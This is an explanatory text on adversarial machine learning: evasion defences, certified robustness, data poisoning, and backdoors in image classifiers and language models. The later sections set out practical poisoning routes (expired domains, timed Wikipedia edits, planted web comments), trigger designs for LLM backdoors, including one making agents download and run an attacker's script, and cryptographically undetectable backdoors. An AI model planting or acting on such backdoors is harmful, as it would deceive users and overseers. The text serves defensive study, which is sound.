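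In the worked example, an attack can shift the linear score by 1.93, so a patient's diagnosis is safe only if the score is further than that from the threshold. Training can make diagnoses safer by reducing the weights on inputs that help only a little, but the model then loses whatever those inputs contributed to its accuracy on unaltered data.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack in training, which cut a digit network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training could fail when r was large, because the network learned to recognise the particular changes the method produced and remained vulnerable to PGD. Training with PGD gave a digit network 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under attack with r = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a network reached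 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack with r = 8/255. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

If the largest loss within r is small enough, no permitted change can fool the model. PGD finds a large loss, but not necessarily the largest, so the network's accuracy against all attacks within r is at most 45.8%.

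### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a defence. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the class the model chooses most often.

Let pA be the probability that the model chooses the leading class under this noise, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Moving the input by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/σ, because the clouds of noisy copies around the old and new inputs still overlap. It can raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The leading class therefore cannot change until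 the two meet, at the distance:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. No change with an overall length below 0.32 can alter the decision. The system has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence. It also certifies only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct.

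In the earlier example, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives δ a length of about 1.74, more than five times this certified radius. Even if the model chose the same class for all 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95. Increasing σ extends the radius, but the added noise could hide a small nodule on a scan. Each diagnosis also requires thousands of runs of the model.

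### The accuracy cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It reports clean accuracy, on unaltered images, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes the Square Attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 models on the leaderboard with that of ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model for r = 8/255 scored 93.6% clean and 75.28% under attack, so for about 18% of all images, a small change turned a correct classification into a wrong one.

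The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model of the same architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers). Bunzel found a baseline with the same architecture for 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94. The gaps in the table are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and bound | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, all matches | Gap, same architecture only |
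|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value within 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, overall length within 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, each value within 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, each value within 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

For an ordinary model with 96% accuracy, a loss of 7.6 points would nearly triple the error rate on unaltered images, from 4% to 11.6%. But the baselines come from published results with different training methods, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the models in the largest group also used extra training data, which may make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Two defended models were more accurate than their baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. A measured average cannot show whether robustness must always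 reduce accuracy, which is a question for theory. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, as Bunzel notes, so the leaderboard may not include the best current defences.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence can score well simply because it disrupts the attack used to test it. Suppose the hospitals round every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to their model. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixels. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Small changes can still affect the model's input, since changing a pixel from 0.249 to 0.251 moves the rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then check the result on the real system.

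An implausibly good result can be a sign that a defence was tested with a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.7 (r = 0.7) on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of just over 0.5 per pixel can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the images apart. The reported accuracy therefore showed only that the attack had failed to find an easy solution.

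Talluri's review describes many defences that failed on retesting. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, their fixed set of attacks, and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A later attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, so a fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated.

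Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, acknowledges that ordinary gradient attacks are unreliable against a new defence. The defence classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class, some of which depend on a first guess by the original classifier. Gradient attacks are unreliable because a small change to the image can switch that guess abruptly. Wang therefore built an attack that works through several substitute models, including the original classifier. This is a stricter test than a standard attack alone, but Wang designed both the defence and the attack, and an outsider may find a route that Wang missed. Mądry and colleagues invited such attempts by releasing their code and publicly challenging others to break their networks.

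Attackers can also use a type of change that a defence wasn't designed for. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack in each case, the models did worse than random guessing. Even if the hospitals' model scored well at r = 8/255, someone might still be able to fool it by slightly rotating a scan.

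## Corrupted training data

Poisoning is a deliberate change to training data, or to the updates that participants compute from it, that makes the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Unlike an evasion attacker, a poisoner acts before or during training and may never query the model. Data can also cause problems without an attacker. Honest error is an unintentional mistake, such as a clerk entering a diagnosis incorrectly. In distribution shift, every record is accurate but the new data differ from the old, as may happen when a hospital replaces its scanner.

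Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates poisoning from noise by who chooses the affected records: a random process in noise, and an attacker with a limit fixed in advance in poisoning. If clerks flip 40% of diagnoses at random, a perfect model disagrees with 40% of the recorded diagnoses, and a model that is wrong about 5% of patients disagrees with 41%. Diochnos explains that random flips at any rate below half preserve the order of the two models, so training on enough records can still find the better one. An attacker who knew which patients the worse model gets wrong could make that model fit the records better by flipping the diagnoses of just over half of those patients, which is little more than 2.5% of all records.

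### How far one record can move a model

A learner that no record could move would learn nothing, so the useful question is how far a record can move it. Take a learner that estimates the typical level of a blood marker. It has 100 honest values with an average of 10, and an attacker adds a single value of 111:

new mean = (100 × 10 + 111) / 101 = 11

The median, the middle value when the values are sorted, barely moves. If the two middle values were 9.9 and 10.1, the median rises from 10.0 to 10.1, and a false value of a million would have the same effect.

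The change in the result when a record joins the training data is that record's influence. For a model with one parameter and n records, a standard approximation is:

change in the parameter ≈ −(gradient of the loss on the new record) / (n × curvature)

The curvature is the rate at which the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameter moves. The mean minimises the average squared loss, so the formula applies to it. For the value 111, the gradient is 2 × (10 − 111) = −202 and the curvature is 2, which gives 202 / 200 = 1.01, close to the true change of 1. The approximation works best when training has settled at a minimum and the change is small. Poison is hard to rule out because a record has a large influence when the model is badly wrong about it, and the model can also be badly wrong about an honest record of an unfamiliar disease.

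Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to bad values by its breakdown point. In Donoho and Huber's version, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) sets out, this is the smallest share of arbitrary values that, when added to a sample of good ones, can push the estimate beyond any limit. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives it as 1/2 for the median and 1/(N + 1), the worst possible, for the mean of N good values. With the 100 good values here, the mean's breakdown point is 1/101. An estimator that always returns 10 has a breakdown point of 1, because it ignores the data.

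An estimate can be badly wrong without breaking down. The contamination model describes smaller shares of poison:

observed distribution = (1 − β) × P + β × Q

Here P is the distribution of honest data, Q is any distribution the attacker chooses, and β is the attacker's share of the data. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) notes that β plays much the same role as the share of added values in the breakdown point. If the attacker adds 25 huge values to the 100 honest ones, β is 20%. The median of all 125 is the 63rd smallest value, which is honest but above the median of the honest values. If the honest values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, the median moves from 10 to about 10.6.

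### A limit that applies to every learner

Classifiers face a stricter limit. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below α only if the share of malicious examples satisfies:

β < α / (1 + α)

For an error of 5%, this is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. Diochnos gives a simpler version of the proof, illustrated here with hospital records. Suppose 95% of honest scans are of a common kind that is easy to classify, and 5% show a rare pattern. The pattern means disease under one rule and health under another, and the hospitals do not know which rule is right. Of the 2,100 records they collect, 2,000 are honest, including 100 correctly labelled scans with the rare pattern. The attacker supplies the other 100, which all show the rare pattern with the wrong diagnosis. The hospitals therefore see the pattern 200 times, half labelled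 "ill" and half "healthy". The attacker could produce the same mixture if the other rule were right, so no learner can tell the two cases apart, and a learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of 5%. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help.

The theorem holds however much computing power and however many examples the learner has, but it relies on strong assumptions. The guarantee must hold for every distribution of honest data, including the one constructed in the proof. The possible rules must include some that agree on one input and disagree on another, which is true of almost any useful set. The attacker can change both the scan and the label, has unlimited computing power, and knows the right rule, the honest distribution and the learner's internal state. Chance decides which examples the attacker may corrupt, so Diochnos would class this as noise, but Kearns and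 Li write that their results also cover an attacker who alters a fixed share of the sample. A model trained on 4.8% poison may still have an error well below 5% if the data lack a rare and ambiguous group.

Kearns and Li also show that if β is below α/4, any rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample has an error below α with high probability. For a 5% error, this allows up to 1.25% of the examples to be poisoned, though finding such a rule may take impractically long. Between α/4 and the upper limit, learning requires more data as β increases. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* proves that the minimum number of examples includes a term proportional to α/Δ², where Δ is the distance of β from the upper limit, so halving this distance quadruples the term.

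### The attacker's optimisation problem

A poisoner has to predict what training will do with the poison. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose poison within the budget to maximise: the attacker's gain from the parameters θ

where θ minimises: the training loss on the honest data plus the poison

The lower level is ordinary training, which the developer carries out without knowing about the poison. At the upper level, the attacker chooses records based on the parameters that training would produce. Adversarial training reverses this order, because the developer chooses parameters while allowing for the attacker's best response.

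For the blood marker, both levels can be solved exactly. The lower level gives the mean, (1,000 + v) / 101, where v is the false value. An attacker who wants a mean of 11 solves for v and gets 111. With a neural network, the attacker would have to train a new model to evaluate each candidate set of poisoned data. Attackers therefore use shortcuts such as the influence formula, a simulation of only a few training steps, or a substitute model.

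An attacker may try to raise the model's average loss over all patients or its loss on one chosen scan. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic theory, including the work of Kearns and Li, considers only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate. Hospitals can detect that kind of attack by testing the model on records they trust, but an attack on one patient may not show up in such a test. Even if that patient's scan were among 10,000 test records, the error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Some poisoning, called a backdoor attack, takes effect only when an input contains a trigger.

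### Poison with correct labels

Having doctors check the diagnoses in the training data is an obvious defence, but it doesn't catch clean-label poison, because the labels are correct. This kind of poison relies on the difference between what a doctor sees in a scan and how the model represents the scan internally.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one diseased scan, the target, as healthy. The attacker takes a scan of a healthy patient and uses gradients, as in evasion, to find a small change that makes the model's internal representation of the scan nearly the same as that of the target. The changed scan still looks healthy, and a doctor labels it "healthy". If the last stage of the model copies the diagnosis of the most similar training scan, one poisoned scan is enough. For example, the poisoned scan might be at a distance of 0.1 from the target, while the nearest unpoisoned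 scan is diseased and at a distance of 0.5. If the last stage is a trained boundary, the attacker may need several poisoned scans to move the boundary so that the target falls on the healthy side.

The attack is easiest when the attacker knows how the model represents scans. This is a realistic worry for hospitals that download a public pre-trained model and retrain only its last layer, since the attacker can download the same model. If a hospital retrains every layer, the representations change and the poison may no longer be close to the target. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity attacks, because an attacker restricted to correct labels can still pursue either goal.

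### Expired domains and timed edits

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider with little money could do it. One way is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses, then serve new images under the old captions. They estimated that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

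Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each dataset they studied, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate simulation on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, and a second attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90% of cases. Because they could not change the captions, they had to find domains whose captions suited the attack, so they allowed a budget of $1,000 instead of $60. They also searched two datasets for past attacks of this kind and found none.

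A second route is to edit Wikipedia just before its articles are copied. Many training sets come from snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the site quickly, but a false edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Each snapshot copies articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict the time for most articles to within about 30 minutes. They estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They expect account blocks and limits on the rate of editing to keep a real attacker well below this figure.

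To prevent the domain attack, a dataset's publisher can store a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the downloader can reject images that do not match. This stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images that their owners have merely resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day before release would let editors catch about 90% of malicious edits, instead of the 50% they catch within five minutes, but the data would be slightly older.

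### Comments and deliberately bad pages

Wikipedia and expired domains make up a small part of the text that language models learn from. Most of the text comes from general web crawls, and many ordinary web pages let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would end up in training data. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the comment's chances of passing each stage on the way into the dataset. To avoid posting on real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

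| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives the extraction of text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the overall rate as 0.15%, but multiplying the rates for each stage gives 0.13%. Poisoning 250 documents has been enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models. To get that many into the dataset at the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only 3.4% of pages have comments, so the attacker would need to post about 6,500 comments, which is feasible with automated tools.

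The filters removed most pages whether or not they contained planted comments. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments. Where the text appears matters more. Planting text in advertisements failed because such crawlers save a version of the page without the advertising text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing invented claims that favoured one company over its rival. The largest model preferred the attacker's company in 52.5% of tests when trained without these claims, 63.7% when they made up 0.001% of the training text, and 71.5% when they made up 0.1%. Further training on clean conversations removed most of the effect. The two poisoned models then preferred the company in 53.6% and 54.0% of tests, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. The experiment covered only three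 pairs of companies, and today's leading models are much larger. The survival figures come from one set of filters and may be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show.

Some poison has already reached real datasets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against companies that collect web data. They found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and one page in FineWeb, a released training dataset. They did not trace the documents into trained models, and one page is unlikely to have a noticeable effect. The more worrying finding is that filters can miss this material. One of the tools serves code with deliberate mistakes, and 66.5% of its samples contained false facts, broken logic or similar defects. A public filter for training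 code accepted 93.6% of its output, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another tool produces endless nonsense pages, and adding a full stop to each paragraph raised the share that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters check format rather than correctness.

### Filtering out the poison

Filters designed to catch poison usually look for records that differ from the rest. In the blood-marker example, a filter might reject everything outside the range from 4 to 16, which is three standard deviations either side of 10. It removes the value of 111, but an attacker who knows the range can add 20 values of 16 and get the same result:

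new mean = (1,000 + 20 × 16) / 120 = 11

With the filter, the attacker needs 20 records instead of one. But the filter also removes the genuine records of every patient whose marker is above 16, and these patients may have the disease the hospitals most need to study.

A filter can offer a guarantee only if the honest data have a distribution of a known shape. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* provides such guarantees for classifiers with a flat boundary, using methods that repeatedly remove outliers. For one broad family of smooth distributions, a fast method tolerates a share of false labels proportional to α³ / log(1/α), where α is the target error. Halving α therefore cuts the guaranteed tolerance to less than an eighth of its previous value. Slower methods tolerated a larger share of false labels.

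### Estimates that resist bad values

Robust estimation keeps suspicious records but limits their effect. Two examples are the median and the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* describes trimmed means as compromises whose breakdown points lie between 0 and 1/2, depending on how much they drop. This protection reduces precision when nobody is attacking. For normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more records than the mean to be equally precise.

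With many inputs, small shifts add up, as they do in evasion. In the earlier example, 20% poison moved the median by about 0.32 standard deviations. If an attacker does this to each of 3,072 independent pixel values, the combined shift has a length of √3,072 × 0.32, or about 18 standard deviations. Better methods avoid this growth by examining the inputs together, but they need more computation and rely on assumptions about how the honest data vary.

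When more than half the data may be false, no method can guarantee a single right answer, because the attacker can invent a complete and consistent alternative to the real data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies learners that return a short list of answers intended to include at least one good one. To choose from the list, the hospitals would need some records they had verified themselves.

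### Voting by separately trained models

A guarantee against any kind of poison, including clean-label poison, is possible if each record can affect only a small part of the system. The hospitals divide their records into separate groups and train one model on each group. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group based only on that record's content, so adding a record does not move the others to different groups. The models then vote on how to classify each scan.

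Suppose there are 250 models, and 170 vote "healthy" while 80 vote "ill". Each record that an attacker adds enters one group and can change at most one vote. If 44 votes change, "healthy" still wins by 126 to 124, so no 44 added records could change this decision, whatever they contained. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models would be safe against only 124 added records, so the guarantee does not cover the data supplier described earlier, who can add 200 scans. To cover 200 records, the hospitals would need at least 401 models that all agree.

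Each model also learns from much less data. If the hospitals have 100,000 records, each of the 250 models trains on about 400. If only 100 of the records show a rare disease, about two-thirds of the models train on no cases of it. If those models all vote "healthy" for a new patient with the disease, they will outvote the rest, and the system will certify the wrong diagnosis as safe against up to 41 poisoned records.

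## Hidden triggers in trained models

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does what the attacker chose when an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on a scan or an odd string of characters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines an error rate for each behavior: how often the backdoor fires on ordinary inputs, and how often it fails to fire on triggered ones. Both must be low. If the attacker wants triggered scans labeled healthy, a model that called every scan healthy would never fail on a triggered one, but hospitals would soon notice that it was useless. A backdoored model can pass their tests because none of their test scans contains the trigger.

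A backdoor exists only if someone has tampered with the data, the code or the parameters, whereas an attacker can create an adversarial example by exploiting whatever the model happened to learn. Poisoning is one way to install a backdoor, but a model's publisher can also write one directly into the parameters. Many poisoning attacks, such as the one on a chosen patient's scan, involve no trigger.

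The best-known early example is BadNets, which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published in 2017. They trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

### Learning a rare pattern

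The toy diagnostic model shows why a few records can be enough. Suppose each record also has an entry t, which is 1 if the laboratory form carries a certain rare code and 0 otherwise:

s = w × x + b + v × t

rate for v = 2(s − y) × t

On a record without the code, t is 0, so the rate is 0 and training doesn't change v. Now an attacker adds records of patients who are clearly ill, with the code and the label "healthy" (y = 0). Assume the clean records keep w and b fixed, so that these patients would score 1 without the code. If v starts at 0 and the step size is 0.05, each poisoned record lowers the score of a patient with the code by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81. After seven poisoned records the score is 0.48, and the model classifies the patient as healthy. Clean records in between don't change this result, however many there are.

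The hospitals need the model to learn exceptions from a few records. If the code stood for a rare genetic condition that makes a high marker harmless, the model would learn that exception from seven accurate records. A training method that ignored patterns with so few examples would block the backdoor, but it would also fail to learn the exception. In real networks, unlike the toy model, each parameter contributes to many patterns, so training on clean records can gradually disturb what the network learned about the trigger.

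### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of these on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest models in this group received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

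The training text for each model included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which reflects how hard text is to predict and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

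The attack's strength varied more across model sizes than its success did. Graphs published by the AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this constant amount with what an attacker would need if success depended on poisoning a constant percentage of the training data, with the smallest model as the baseline.

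| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Under the older assumption of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker planting comments on web pages would need to plant about 6,500 comments for 250 poisoned documents to survive, and about 140,000 for 5,400 to survive.

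Souly and colleagues found much the same with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three points in its original training. Four batches of poisoned text were enough each time, although the model had seen four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed. So did putting more of them in each batch, perhaps because the number of separate training steps with poison matters.

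### Training on clean data afterwards

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, although every version had worked almost perfectly at first. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and training on about 100,000 clean examples then reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

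Souly and colleagues weakened the backdoor faster with a more direct treatment, training the language-switching models on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo about 100 brought it below 30%. But these examples corrected the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a hospital that suspects a backdoor does not know which behaviour to correct. They also did not apply any of these treatments to the 72 gibberish models, so the experiment does not establish how long the 250-document backdoor would last in a finished product.

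### Larger models and more complex behaviour

Gibberish is easy to plant and measure. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour but did not repeat the original experiment. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made a model download a script from the attacker's server and run it. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

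The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained each model in three clean stages to follow instructions and use commands. The table shows the percentage of prompts containing the trigger for which the final model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, when poison made up 0.1% of the first-stage text.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
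|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they matched clean models on standard tests. The results in the table come from poisoned documents that stated the rule as a technical fact, for example in a note about a software change. When the documents were instead sample conversations that showed the behaviour, success with the file-path trigger in the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. A filter for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more effective poison.

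All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so these results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. They suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues also tried only 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare string and the largest model. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. The command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single training run, but it is a reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to every kind of backdoor.

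### A digital signature as the trigger

Someone who supplies the whole model can hide a backdoor much better than someone who only poisons its data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that such a supplier can use a digital signature as the trigger. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. Here is a toy version:

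signature = remainder when message⁷ is divided by 33

check: the remainder when signature³ is divided by 33 must equal the message

In a small example, the secret key is 7 and the public key consists of 3 and 33. To sign the message 4, the signer calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone with the public key can calculate 16³, which is 4,096, and divide it by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers this small, so real schemes use far larger ones and add further protection against forgery.

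Suppose a dishonest publisher adds a small component to the hospitals' model. The component reads a message from the main brightness values of a scan and a signature from the last binary digit of a few thousand pixels. If the signature is valid, the model answers "healthy", and otherwise it gives its usual diagnosis. The publisher can take any scan of a diseased lung, compute the signature and write it into those digits, which changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 256. Nobody else can do this, even after seeing many triggered scans, because the model contains only the public key.

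"Undetectable" has two meanings here, and both concern what an algorithm can do in a realistic time. Under black-box undetectability, a tester who can only send inputs cannot distinguish the backdoored model from the original. The signature backdoor meets this standard, and even a tester who reads the parameters cannot find an input on which the two models differ. But that tester might recognise the component that checks signatures. White-box undetectability is stricter and requires that even a tester with all the parameters and the training data cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor.

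Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability only for simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. One such network computes:

score = w₁cos(2πa₁) + ... + wₙcos(2πaₙ)

Each a is a randomly weighted sum of the inputs plus a random constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The attacker draws the weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts every a by almost exactly a whole number plus a half, which reverses the sign of each cosine. For example, if a is 0.1, its cosine term is 0.81, and a shift of 3.5 changes it to −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the score does too, and the decision flips. Anyone who sees one scan with and without the key can subtract one version from the other and reuse the difference, a weakness the signature does not have.

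The proofs depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

| Backdoor | Models covered | Undetectable under | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Black-box access | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Hidden pattern, cosine units | One layer of fixed random features | White-box access | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
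| Hidden pattern, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) | One layer of fixed random features | White-box access | Finding a weak, sparse pattern in random data is hard |

Much of modern cryptography relies on the first two assumptions, so a defender can't reasonably expect them to be false. The restriction to random features matters more in practice because modern networks train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive such training. They do prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, including one with a signature backdoor, so that every gradient is zero. Further training by gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, although an engineer would probably notice that the model had stopped learning.

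Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only poison labelled data cannot obtain this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the triggers too. If the rule for recognising triggers were too hard for the defender to learn, the poisoned model could not learn it either.

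Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position, the attacker's model distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a cryptographic key, both stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, even though the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples. The defender in these tests received labelled triggers, whereas a hospital would first have to find them. The theorem also does not cover poisoned data in which the attacker has tuned the inputs, and not only the labels, to the secret.

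### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without any need to see them. The methods require some knowledge of the structure of the correct answers.

Suppose the true risk of a disease is 0.1 times a blood marker, and a supplied model is right at nearly every level but has a backdoor that gives a risk of 0 at a marker of 7. To find the risk at 7, the hospitals query the model at two other random levels, say 2 and 4, and get 0.2 and 0.4. The straight line through these points gives 0.7 at a marker of 7. They repeat this with other random pairs and take the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm. An attacker could defeat the method only by corrupting many levels, and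 the hospitals would discover that by testing the model's accuracy on random records.

Randomised smoothing also combines several of the model's outputs, but it uses inputs close to the original one. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The newer method uses random points that can lie anywhere in the range of inputs, so the attacker cannot prepare for them in the same way.

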